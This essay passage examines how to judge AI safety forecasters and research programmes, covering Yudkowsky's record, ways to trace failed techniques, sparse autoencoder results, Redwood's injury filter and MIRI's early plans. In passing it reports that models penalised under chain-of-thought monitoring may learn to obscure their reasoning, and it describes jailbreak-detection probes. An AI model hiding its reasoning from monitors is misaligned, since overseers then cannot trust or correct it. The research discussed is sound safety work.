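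Some contemporaries also did better on particular points. In a 1998 exchange, Yudkowsky argued for letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality, and Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without any motivation to act morally. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, accepts that Yudkowsky failed to foresee the enormous success of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. He also accepts that Shane Legg of DeepMind and Dario Amodei did better. The comparison with contemporaries therefore supports Yudkowsky's view that AI risk should be taken seriously, but it gives very little support to a probability near 100%.

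How much this matters depends on what people want from him. Ngo argued that deference is mainly useful for learning which ideas deserve attention, and that a probability double what it should be rarely changes a decision. The safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed. He argued that if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, work to prevent extinction from a pandemic matters in only one case in 10,000, but if the chance is below 50%, it matters in more than half.

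### What counts as a track record

The same people also argued about the term "track record". Yudkowsky had said he came off better than Hanson in their debate, and had named Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as others who had made correct bold predictions. A critic writing as Jotto objected that this wasn't a meaningful track record, because nobody had stated the predictions precisely enough to score them. Bensinger then noticed that Jotto had shared Garfinkel's post, whose examples were just as hard to score.

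Bensinger was right that hits and misses should be judged by the same standard, so if unscored statements can count against Yudkowsky, they can also count for him. Jotto reasonably replied that when people claim to have anticipated events well without making scorable forecasts, critics have nothing else to check. But that justifies only using such statements as evidence. Neither Yudkowsky's list of successes nor Garfinkel's list of failures is a track record, because each leaves out whatever would count the other way.

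Some qualitative evidence should still count. Bensinger guessed that even a hundred forecasts about AI benchmarks would supply only 1% to 10% of the evidence for judging how well someone thinks about artificial general intelligence. I'd put the share higher, but people can judge the quality of an argument by reading it, without waiting for an outcome, and they should call this an assessment of the argument.

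### Matthews changes his mind

Dylan Matthews reached a much more favourable verdict on a whole community in his 2026 essay, *The AI people have been right a lot*. In 2015 he went to an effective altruism conference as a journalist. He thought the movement was mainly about malaria nets and better conditions for hens, but most of the people he met wanted to talk about AI. He worried in a Vox article that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting them. He now considers it extremely obvious that he was wrong, and says he trusts these people "much, much more".

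Matthews now works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, so his employer benefits if readers trust the field. But people don't usually enjoy announcing that they got a big story wrong.

He is careful about what the community got right. In his account, its members were open to the idea that AI could prove hugely important. They thought it would probably improve quickly, that it had a significant chance of transforming social, political and economic life, and that helping society adapt was one of the most important things to do with a career. He doesn't say they were right about how dangerous AI is, and notes that they disagreed about that then and still do.

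These claims differ in how well events can support them. The claim that AI would improve quickly was a real prediction, and it came true. A claim that something has "a significant chance" of happening is compatible with almost any outcome. Being open to an idea that proved right is weak evidence of good judgment, since the same people may have been open to many others that came to nothing. The claim about careers depends partly on whether the work did any good.

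Commenters on the essay concentrated on that last point. One, who had long dismissed AI safety, now accepted that the community had been right about AI progress but saw no clear evidence that it had made AI safer. This commenter argued that AI companies would have wanted to understand and control their products anyway. Others replied by listing better-staffed government institutes, training programmes and new research methods. Another reader pointed out that these are steps towards a better outcome, and that the sceptic had asked whether they had led to one. Someone else suggested that early safety work may have helped start the race between AI companies sooner. The essay's evidence supports only the claim that the community had foresight, and none of these comments weakens that claim.

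### Who and what the essay leaves out

Matthews recalls talking to three people at the conference. Chris Olah went on to co-found Anthropic and more or less founded the field that studies the inner workings of AI models. Amanda Askell shaped the personality of Anthropic's Claude, and Buck Shlegeris founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. Matthews says most of the names were new to him at the time and he doesn't remember all of them. It is much easier to remember meeting someone who later became famous. The people he forgot may include some who also bet their careers on AI and achieved little, and he cannot count them.

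Two of his three examples weren't working on AI safety full-time in 2015, so a list of "AI people" drawn up at the conference might have left them out. The essay names the members of the main panel on AI, who included Bostrom, Soares, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, but doesn't examine their predictions. A fairer test would be to look up what everyone on the conference's programme and attendee list had written about AI by then. It should include those who stayed with malaria nets, since some of them may have expected rapid AI progress too.

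The essay does admit some failures. Matthews mentions the Extropians, a group of futurists with whom both Yudkowsky and Bostrom corresponded in the 1990s, as a case where this kind of speculation went badly wrong. He also says that two forecasters he trusts, Cotra and Peter Wildeford, greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue for 2025. But he leaves out several things that the wider community got wrong or probably got wrong:

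- Yudkowsky expected that a small team could build a transformative AI with little computing power. The leading systems came from companies that use enormous amounts of it.
- He did not foresee how well deep learning would work, though some others in the community did.
- An influential earlier report by Cotra pointed to about 2050 for artificial general intelligence. This is still unresolved, but it now looks late. The commenter who had dismissed AI safety once found the report's date ludicrously optimistic and now thinks it was pessimistic.

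The success still counts despite these errors, which suggest that the community was much better at seeing that AI would matter than at predicting how or when it would arrive.

In 2015, Matthews thought that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He now trusts such institutions less. But deferring to them could be a good rule even if it failed once, and judging it by its most spectacular failure is a form of outcome bias. To find out whether it was a bad rule, he would need to look at the other small groups that were making dramatic claims about technology in 2015 and count how many of them the institutions were right to ignore.

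I think the evidence supports his modest practical conclusion. He still doubts that AI will produce economic growth of 30% a year, but he will now listen to the argument, which he would once have dismissed outright. One commenter wanted to extend the same trust much further, to people who take seriously the possibility that AI systems are conscious. Those are mostly different people from the ones who predicted AI progress, and there is no agreed test for consciousness, so an accurate forecast of AI progress is almost no evidence about whether they are right.

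A good forecasting record justifies the most trust on questions about the same subject that need the same skill. Someone who has repeatedly and correctly predicted what AI models would be able to do a year later deserves some trust about the following year. Their probability of human extinction deserves much less extra trust, because it also depends on how future AI systems will behave and how governments will respond. In the tournament described earlier, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with the extinction risks they expected, so knowing who was more accurate doesn't help in choosing between high and low estimates.

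### A template for one person's record

A fair record of one person can be quite short. For Yudkowsky, it could look like this:

1. Search rule: include every checkable statement about future technology in his public essays, debates and mailing-list posts up to the end of 2021. If there are too many, draw a random sample. An admirer and a critic should search separately and combine their lists before grading anything.
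2. Dates: record when he wrote each statement, when he last edited it and how old he was. The nanotechnology essay exists in at least two versions. Garfinkel quotes one in which the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler expects the technology in 2013, and Bensinger quotes one that says 2015.
3. Exact wording: copy the hedges too. The 2001 forecast about his team's AI came with the warning that it was "only a guess", which Garfinkel left out.
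4. Contemporaries: find out what informed people said at the time, including those who agreed with him. Yudkowsky's guess for nanotechnology was only a few years earlier than Drexler's, so being wrong about the date says less about his judgment than it would if experts had been saying 2060.
5. Relevance: before grading, note which present claim each statement bears on. The nanotechnology date is relevant to how soon he expects AI to become dangerous, but hardly at all to whether a particular safety technique will work.

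## Tracing safety techniques, including those that failed or were dropped

Techniques are harder to trace than a person's predictions because a technique can change its name, merge with another one, or disappear when the only person working on it changes jobs. To learn which ideas worked, a researcher can start from an old list of ideas and find out what happened to each one. The more tempting approach, tracing the methods AI companies use now back to their origins, leaves out almost every failure.

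### Starting from an old survey

From 2016 to 2021, a writer known as Larks reviewed each year's AI safety research to help donors choose between organisations. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a survey from about 2022, lists this series among several earlier overviews. Yearly "shallow reviews" of technical AI safety followed from 2023. The shallow reviews are the easiest to use as a sampling frame because they group papers into research agendas with similar methods or aims, while Larks grouped them by organisation.

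All of these surveys miss some ideas. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* comes from Arb Research, the consultancy that graded the science fiction writers, and covers about 70 agendas with some 800 links. The team spent about two hours on each entry, up from about one for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. The team used only public information and says it mostly captured work that is easy to write papers about. If somebody at a company tried an idea for three months and gave up, the idea probably never reached the list. A record based on such a survey can show how ideas fared once they were public, but not how many were dropped earlier.

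The list of live agendas should come from an old edition, because Arb moves agendas it knows to be inactive to a section called the "Graveyard". This helps anyone looking for failures, but it leaves only surviving and new agendas in the main list of the newest edition.

Someone has to trace each idea by hand because the editions of Arb's review don't match up. The categories change every year, and the number of links grew from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the team looked harder. Names also change. In 2023, some researchers were working on "externalised reasoning oversight", which meant making a model reason in plain English, reading that reasoning, and penalising anything that looked dangerous. The 2025 review lists 17 outputs for a similar agenda called "chain of thought monitoring", but warns that models penalised this way may learn to obscure their reasoning.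 Researchers kept the monitoring under a new name, but the penalties had come to look counterproductive.

The list also needs checking. A commenter from AE Studio, a company whose research the 2025 review covers, pointed out that three of the company's listed outputs had working links but titles that seemed to be invented. A listed critique of the company's work did not appear to exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had introduced the errors. A researcher searching for those titles ten years later would have wrongly recorded three papers as lost.

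### Deciding what counts as failure

The researcher can then give each idea one of five codes.

| Code | When to use it |
| --- | --- |
| In use | People outside the original team apply the technique to current models |
| Absorbed | The technique survives as part of another one, perhaps under a new name |
| Tested and failed | A sound test gave a result below a mark set in advance |
| Dropped untested | Work stopped before anyone ran such a test |
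| Unresolved | Work continues, the tests conflict, or nobody can find out what happened |

The first two codes describe what people did with a technique, not whether it made anything safer. For example, RLHF is popular partly because it makes models more useful, as Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. The record therefore needs another column for whether each technique did what its inventors claimed.

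It is best to write down what would count as failure before researching any technique, because otherwise it is easy to be lenient with a famous technique and strict with a forgotten one. Dung and Mai define a failure mode as any condition under which a technique has a real chance of not keeping an AI system safe. They argue that every technique has some, so having a failure mode can't be the test of whether a technique failed.

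A more useful criterion combines a specific claim with a test and a comparison. In AI debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the assumption that the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood. The researcher could decide in advance that debate has failed if judges choose the right answer no more often after a debate than after hearing from a single AI.

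A negative result may also come from a bad experiment. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) separates failures of method, such as too small a sample, from sound experiments that found no effect, and adds a category for cases where the cause is unclear. Only a sound experiment that found no effect justifies the code "tested and failed". An idea whose only test was flawed or ambiguous is still unresolved. Ideas that were dropped untested aren't failures either, since the money may have run out, but they stay in the denominator.

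### When ideas cannot be traced

Even a careful search will leave gaps. Suppose a researcher looks up 40 ideas from an old survey and finds that 12 succeeded, 10 failed, and 18 cannot be traced. The success rate then depends on what the researcher assumes about those 18.

| Treatment of the 18 untraced ideas | Successes | Total | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 12 | 22 | 55% |
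| Assume that they all failed | 12 | 40 | 30% |
| Assume that they all succeeded | 30 | 40 | 75% |

The 55% figure is right only if the untraced ideas succeeded about as often as the traced ones, which is unlikely because successful ideas usually leave more traces. The range from 30% to 75% doesn't need that assumption. It is 45 percentage points wide because 18 of the 40 ideas (45%) are untraced, so the only way to narrow it is to trace more of them.

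The researcher can trace a random sample of the 18 missing ideas instead of all of them. Suppose they pick six, write to the people who worked on them, and learn that one succeeded and five failed. The researcher now knows of 13 successes and is still missing 12 ideas, so the true success rate lies between 33% and 63%. If the six are typical, about three of the 18 succeeded, and the best estimate is 15 out of 40, or 38%. The sample is small, but because it is random, it is better evidence about the missing ideas than the 22 that were easy to find.

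Gaps of this size are realistic. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) describes an eight-year project that tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent cancer biology papers. The project repeated only 50, and the effects were 85% smaller on average than in the original papers. None of the papers described its methods fully enough for others to repeat the work from the text alone. For the other 143 experiments, nobody learned whether the results would hold up.

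### Claims that nobody has checked lately

A published claim can also hold up for a few years and then fail. If researchers last checked a claim two years after publication, it is censored, meaning that it held up for at least two years but its status after that is unknown. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a trial early, and often handle it with a method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958.

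In another invented example, researchers overturn three of ten published claims, one each in years 1, 2 and 4. Of the seven not overturned, researchers last checked one in year 2, two in year 3 and four in year 5. The Kaplan-Meier method calculates the share of claims still under observation that survived each year, then multiplies those shares together.

| Year | Claims under observation | Overturned | Share surviving the year | Share surviving so far |
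| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 7/7 | 80% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 64% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 4/4 | 64% |

Nine claims remain under observation at the start of year 2. One falls that year and another is checked for the last time, which leaves seven for year 3. Two more are checked for the last time in year 3, which leaves five for year 4. The claim that falls in year 4 lowers the estimate so much because it is one of five claims instead of one of ten.

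Seven of the ten claims had held up when last checked, but three of those seven were last checked in year 2 or 3. The five-year survival rate is therefore 70% at best. Leaving those three out gives four survivors out of seven, or 57%, which is too low because it ignores the years they did survive.

The 64% estimate assumes that people stop checking claims for reasons unrelated to whether the claims are true. That is doubtful in research, where people may stop testing a claim because they have quietly stopped believing it. If all three unchecked claims were wrong by year 5, only 40% of the claims would have survived. With ten claims, the estimate also has a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

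Allowing for a paper's age is especially important in AI safety because most of the literature is new. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers accepted at ten major AI conferences from 2020 to 2025, and classed 2,182 of them as AI safety. Safety's share of papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Given the size of the conferences, that is about 35 papers in 2020 and 1,290 in 2025, so almost 60% of the safety papers date from 2025. Most of the safety papers have had little time to be proved wrong, so simply counting the claims that haven't been refuted would make the field look very reliable.

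### Results that never appear

Publication bias is hard to measure because it requires knowing about unpublished studies. Antidepressants are a rare case where researchers could measure it. Drug companies had to register any trial they wanted to use for drug approval with the US Food and Drug Administration, and the agency kept its own verdict on each one.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared those verdicts with what medical journals published. The agency had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, or 51%, and journals published all but one of these. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if they were positive, and only 3 were published in line with the agency's verdict. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials, or 94%, looked positive.

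Missing trials account for only about half of the distortion. If all 14 published negative trials had been described honestly, 37 of the 51 published trials, or 73%, would have looked positive. The rest of the rise, from 73% to 94%, comes from the 11 trials that were made to look better than they were. Whoever traces a technique therefore has to find every paper and also compare each abstract with the results.

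In a registered report, a journal reviews a study's plan and promises to publish the result whatever it is. According to Lee, 96% of 152 standard psychology papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. If unpublished negative results were the only cause of this gap, positive results would have to be about 30 times as likely to be published as negative ones. For the antidepressant trials, the ratio was only 2.5. Other causes probably contributed in psychology, such as researchers trying several analyses until one gives a positive result. Researchers may also choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, in which case the comparison overstates the bias.

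Researchers, as well as journals, filter out null results. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study of social science experiments in which researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up a strong result than a null one, and strong results were 40 points more likely to be published. Many of the missing papers were never written, so asking researchers might uncover results that a search for rejected manuscripts would not.

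A weak baseline is the usual sign of trouble in machine learning. Lee describes a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. In 93% of them, the researchers said their method beat the standard ones, but 79% of those claims (about 60 articles) relied on a comparison with a weak version of the standard method.

Chauhan proposes measuring the overall distortion with a "null result gap", the share of published claims presented as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology, Chauhan puts it at 92% minus 36%, or 56 percentage points. This is a rough estimate, since the 36% comes from one project that tried to repeat 100 studies, and a failed repetition doesn't prove that the original was wrong. A record of safety techniques could include the same measure only if enough people had tried to repeat the original results.

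### Ten alignment papers

There are signs that few people have traced safety techniques in a way that includes those that failed or were dropped. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers for five good practices. The intervals in the table account for the small sample.

| Practice | Papers that followed it | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
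| Reporting worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Discussing limitations | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research, because even the top of the interval is only 28%. This conclusion is less certain than the numbers make it seem, because Navaie coded all ten papers alone. Nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed, and the intervals don't account for that kind of error.

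The definition can also miss later replications, because a paper passed only if it cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Outsiders can do an audit before publication, but they can rarely replicate a paper before they have read it. Some of the ten may have been replicated since, and finding out would require searching the later papers that cite them.

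The high score for limitations is good news, though Navaie points out that the standard was deliberately easy to meet. A team can be frank about the weaknesses of the experiments it reports and still leave out experiments that failed. Complete reporting comes closer to measuring publication bias, and only one paper met that standard. A larger study with at least 30 papers and two coders is in progress.

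### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a useful case for such a record because researchers published strong hopes for them, then strong negative results, and still kept using them. They are a tool for examining what happens inside a language model. As the model processes text, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A model may represent more concepts than it has numbers by letting the concepts overlap, so each number doesn't necessarily stand for one concept.

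A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that tries to undo this overlap. It turns the activations x into a much longer list of values z, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the few that remain:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern the autoencoder has learned, called a feature or latent, and each z is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training pushes the autoencoder to rebuild x accurately while using as few features as possible. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to name it. For instance, one feature of Google's Gemma 2 model responds to mentions of living rooms.

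Two papers from 2023, by Bricken and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues, led many researchers to work on sparse autoencoders. Researchers soon trained autoencoders with a million features or more, and Google DeepMind publicly released a large collection of autoencoders for its Gemma models. The most ambitious hope was that the features would be the model's real concepts. Since nobody knows what those concepts are, most researchers measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the model's activations. That accuracy is easy to improve but may have little to do with how useful the autoencoder is.

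*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found only a few papers in which sparse autoencoders had helped with a practical task. Researchers used them in one paper to remove bias from a classifier and in another to stop a model from writing a certain kind of code. Each paper studied a single example, and the quality of the baselines varied. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two negative results, which they called surprisingly few.

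They then ran a much broader test on 113 datasets to see whether probes built on autoencoder features would help someone who already had ordinary probes. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to detect something from a model's activations, such as whether a headline made the front page. For each dataset, they chose the best method using one part of the data and scored it on another. This prevents a form of survivorship bias, because someone who tries dozens of autoencoders and reports the one with the best final score may have picked one that did well by chance.

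With plenty of clean data, the autoencoder probe was the chosen method on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding it to the available methods made average performance slightly worse. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected it to do better in difficult conditions, so they also tried small samples, unbalanced samples and wrong labels, but it gave no meaningful improvement in any of them. When they changed the kind of text between training and testing, for example by switching languages, it often did worse than an ordinary probe.

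The researchers had hoped for the opposite result. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they say they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared whenever they found a strong baseline. They describe the findings as substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier. If they had stopped after the first round, the record would contain another success. The paper by Kantamneni and colleagues appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, so a negative result can be published at one of the field's main conferences.

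Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported their own negative results with autoencoders in 2025. They wanted to detect users with harmful intentions, including those who disguised their requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data, and one using about 20 features fitted it but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap with ordinary probes.

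This comparison is slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because they had helped the team notice accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The team removed these differences, which may have kept the ordinary probes from relying on them. Smith and colleagues mention this but think they could have found the problem in other ways.

The researchers changed course because several other groups had also found negative results, while the clear successes were few and mostly in narrow settings. They decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but keep the method as one tool among others. They also thought the field had probably invested too much in it.

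Smith and colleagues published all this as an informal post because they did not think it suited a paper. Anyone tracing the technique only through conference proceedings would miss one of the most important decisions in its history.

Research continued after the negative results. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 44 outputs from the year to November 2025 on sparse coding, the agenda that includes sparse autoencoders. Only attempts to attack current models have more, with 57. These counts measure activity, however, and some of the 44 outputs may be negative results.

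In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew, and reported that autoencoders found only 9% of them. The conference version makes the narrower claim that three of the four designs found 7–9% of the true features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Real language models may differ from artificial data, but the experiment confirms that accurate reconstruction is a poor sign that an autoencoder has found the right features.

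In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the evidence by arguing that sparse autoencoders may be weak at acting on concepts researchers already know, such as harmful intent, but are especially good at discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for, such as the stray brackets. The distinction is plausible, but they drew it after seeing the results, so hindsight may have made it look neater than it is. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simpler methods could uncover accidental patterns in data about as well as sparse autoencoders.

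By October 2026, *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) described sparse autoencoders as "now widely used" for extracting readable features. Coding the technique as a whole would hide most of this history, so it is better to code each claim about it separately.

| Claim about sparse autoencoders | Code at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Their features are the model's real concepts | Unresolved, with serious evidence against it |
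| They beat simple probes at detecting known concepts | Tested and failed, for current versions |
| They help researchers notice unexpected patterns | In use, but their advantage over simpler methods is disputed |

The record should also include the date of the assessment, because someone classifying the technique as a whole would probably have called it promising in 2024 but might have called it a failure in spring 2025.

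### A team that corrected its own success story

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an unusually open account of a project that fell short. The team wanted a filter so reliable that a story-writing model would practically never describe someone getting hurt. They used adversarial training, in which people searched for passages that the filter wrongly let through and the team retrained the filter on them. Ziegler and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, reported that finding a new mistake then took about twice as long, rising from 13 to 26 minutes for people with a software tool to help them and from 20 to 44 minutes for people without it.

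Later that year, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood wrote that it had fallen well short of its goal. Some failures still turned up in randomly chosen passages, and adversarial training had not made them any rarer. Redwood also added a note to its original announcement saying the tone had been too positive for such weak results.

Redwood's project supported the modest claim that adversarial training makes a filter harder to fool, so someone who read only the paper might classify it as a success. But the team's goal was near-perfect reliability, and by that standard the project counts as "tested and failed". The failure was easy to recognise because Redwood had stated this goal openly. A team with a vaguer aim could have published the paper and added nothing further.

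### Preregistration and what it costs

Researchers can make future techniques easier to trace by preregistering their experiments, which means publishing the hypothesis and plan before collecting results. Readers can then tell a prediction from an explanation the researchers thought of afterwards. Preregistration also creates a public list of experiments, including those that never lead to a paper, much as the US Food and Drug Administration's files did for antidepressant trials.

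AI researchers rarely preregister their studies. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams mention preregistration workshops at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2020 and 2021, but such initiatives attracted few submissions, and AI conferences do not require preregistration. Navaie's study of alignment papers is an exception. It registered the sample size, the five practices and the coding rules, so readers will be able to check whether the full study follows the plan, and will notice if the study never appears.

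Preregistration has drawbacks. Researchers who have preregistered studies report more stress and longer projects, although Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams say they still recommend it overall. Delay may be a bigger problem in AI than in psychology, since a model can be out of date before a slow study of it ends. Some plans would also reveal dangerous information or company secrets. Navaie would allow researchers to withhold dangerous details if they document what they left out and why.

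Filing a study plan in advance doesn't oblige researchers to publish the result. Registered reports do more to reduce publication bias, because the journal has already agreed to publish the result whatever it is, but reviewers must read the plan before work can start.

Preregistration also suits some kinds of research better than others. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder to look for surprises can't specify them in advance, but could explore first and then register a test of whether the autoencoder finds more real problems in a new dataset than a simpler method does in the same number of hours. For a two-day trial, writing the plan might take as long as the experiment, and a public log entry on what the team tried and why it stopped would be enough to keep the idea traceable.

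## Comparing older research programmes with current ones

We can't judge whether one period of research was better than another from the history of a single technique. In 2026 Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and later worked at OpenAI, compared whole periods in a series of LessWrong posts, starting with *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*. He argued that researchers in the early 2010s treated alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals we want, as a hard scientific problem, and that most of their successors don't.

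### Ngo's case for the early work

Ngo calls the early community around LessWrong "a beacon of intellectual clarity". In his view, science advances when people develop new concepts that together replace an old way of thinking, as Newton and Darwin did. He thinks early alignment researchers were trying to do this, while most current ones make gradual improvements to existing models. He says a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic told him the best way to track its progress was to use Claude and see how aligned it was.

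The difference matters to Ngo because good scientific theories often hold far outside the conditions in which people first tested them. Alignment researchers need such theories because they want methods that will still work on AIs much smarter than any they can study now. Ngo argues that if their work isn't scientific in this sense, they should expect most of its effects to be unpredictable side effects.

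He thinks agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, is the only subfield that still consistently aims at such progress. Traditional decision theories treat an agent as separate from its surroundings. Agent foundations researchers ask what changes when the agent is part of the world it reasons about, or when other agents can read its code.

One of Ngo's examples is a result about two programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each program can read the other's code, and it cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Otherwise, it betrays. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate. So the programs can prove that "both cooperate" is true if it is provable. The logician Martin Löb proved that any statement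 with this property is provable. The proof therefore exists, both programs find it, and they cooperate.

Ngo admits that nobody has yet built on the deepest early results in ways that make their depth obvious. He also admits that some well-known early papers are straightforward analyses of ideas that fit into one sentence, though he thinks no other community could reliably produce them. He has a stake in this question because he now works on agent foundations. But he was fairly dismissive of that work for his first five years in the field, so it would be unfair to attribute his view to old loyalties.

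He names outstanding results from the early period and compares them with typical work today, which weakens the comparison. Hindsight may make it easier to see who was aiming at conceptual breakthroughs, as he says, but it is also easy to forget the people who aimed at breakthroughs and never produced one.

### Doubts about agent foundations

One commenter, who had supplied the main result behind the paper on cooperating programs, called agent foundations an "extremely fun field of math/philosophy" but saw little connection with the AIs that companies are developing now. People usually overrate the importance of their own work, so this is stronger evidence than the same remark from an outsider. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) was already "really, really skeptical" of abstract work on decision theory.

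Another commenter thought that intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Ngo replied by asking whether people wouldn't have said the same about motion before Newton, life before Darwin and mathematical reasoning before Turing. His examples show that a messy subject can turn out to have a simple theory, but they are all successes, so they don't show how often that happens. Ngo concedes that it hasn't happened in every field.

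A third said that not much seemed to have come out of agent foundations. The usual defence is that hardly anyone has worked on it, at least compared with deep learning. A reply in the thread also said that the leading agent foundations researchers would agree that the field could yield a theory as powerful as expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. These researchers know the field best, but they are also the people who stayed in it, and most of those who lost faith now work on something else.

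The disagreement is partly about which work belongs to which programme. A commenter who thought technical safety had become "surprisingly good" listed several promising lines of research, including game theory for many agents and a theory of agents based on causal graphs. Ngo liked them too, but replied that none required hands-on work with language models, and that he would count at least those two as agent foundations. A definition that broad credits much of the best new theory to the older programme.

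The same commenter said events had vindicated Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had expected that researchers could work on alignment using existing kinds of AI. Ngo answered that Amodei and Christiano had made a prediction and also proposed a research strategy. He accepts that the prediction was right, since AI has advanced a long way without any fundamentally new understanding of intelligence, but he doesn't think this shows the strategy was good.

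### What MIRI planned to build

Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory is among the early achievements Ngo praises, thought Ngo's account left out a serious mistake. MIRI had planned for a small team, which might include only one philosopher, to build a "Friendly" AI (its early term for an aligned one) that would repeatedly improve itself. Ngo had criticised Open Philanthropy for giving MIRI too little money, but Dai replied that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for this attempt.

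Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had the plan in 2016. He also argued that the plan "failed gracefully", because its first step was to solve agent foundations instead of spending a lot of money and computing power on systems that nobody understood. MIRI wouldn't build anything dangerous if it couldn't solve the theory, and solving it would give MIRI a much better understanding of its situation before going further.

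Dated documents show that the plan was real. MIRI (2024) recounts that its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, and turned to alignment around 2003. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design of a benevolent AI. In a video first posted in 2011 or earlier, Yudkowsky said that someone had to build one and that "'Someone' is us". Eli Tyre quotes the video in the discussion below Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025).

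MIRI had softened its position by June 2013. Its *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) quotes new bylaws under which MIRI would build such an AI only "as necessary". Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's head, hoped this wouldn't be necessary, but noted that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI "or at least, a functional equivalent" building it. Yudkowsky met Holden Karnofsky, Amodei and others that October. According to the transcript in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he described the mission as "just go do it", though not necessarily in MIRI's basement.

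The evidence for 2016 is thinner. Dai relies on the lack of a clear retraction and on the account of Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and later told him that it was recruiting for a serious push towards building advanced AI. In December 2017, MIRI published a different plan, in which a "strategically adequate" project would build an AI with only the abilities needed to end the period of greatest danger (MIRI, 2017). MIRI thought that no existing project met its conditions, which implies that it didn't count itself. It planned to share what it learned with leading developers. But a year later it decided to keep most of its new research secret, so outsiders can't rule out that it was also trying to build something.

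Dai is therefore right about the plan up to about 2013, and may be right about 2016. In the second post of *What just happened?*, Ngo cites Dai and accepts that MIRI tried to build such an AI itself.

People had largely forgotten the plan to build the AI. Dai remarks that it now takes hard-to-find evidence to establish what everyone on LessWrong knew 12 years earlier. Oliver Habryka, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, at first doubted that this had ever been the main plan. After rereading old discussions, he was more convinced that people had seriously argued for it. This is the best sign of selective memory in the debate, since the early theorems are still famous while the early strategy was nearly forgotten.

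Dai also tried to judge the plan without outcome bias. He argued that even in 2013, before anyone knew how hard alignment would be, people had good reason to think a small team could overlook hidden dangers. Steven Byrnes, partly playing devil's advocate, answered that a very bad plan can still be the best one available. Dai proposed instead to produce more geniuses through cloning or embryo selection and delay AI until they grew up. Byrnes expected extra geniuses to speed up dangerous AI as much as they would speed up alignment.

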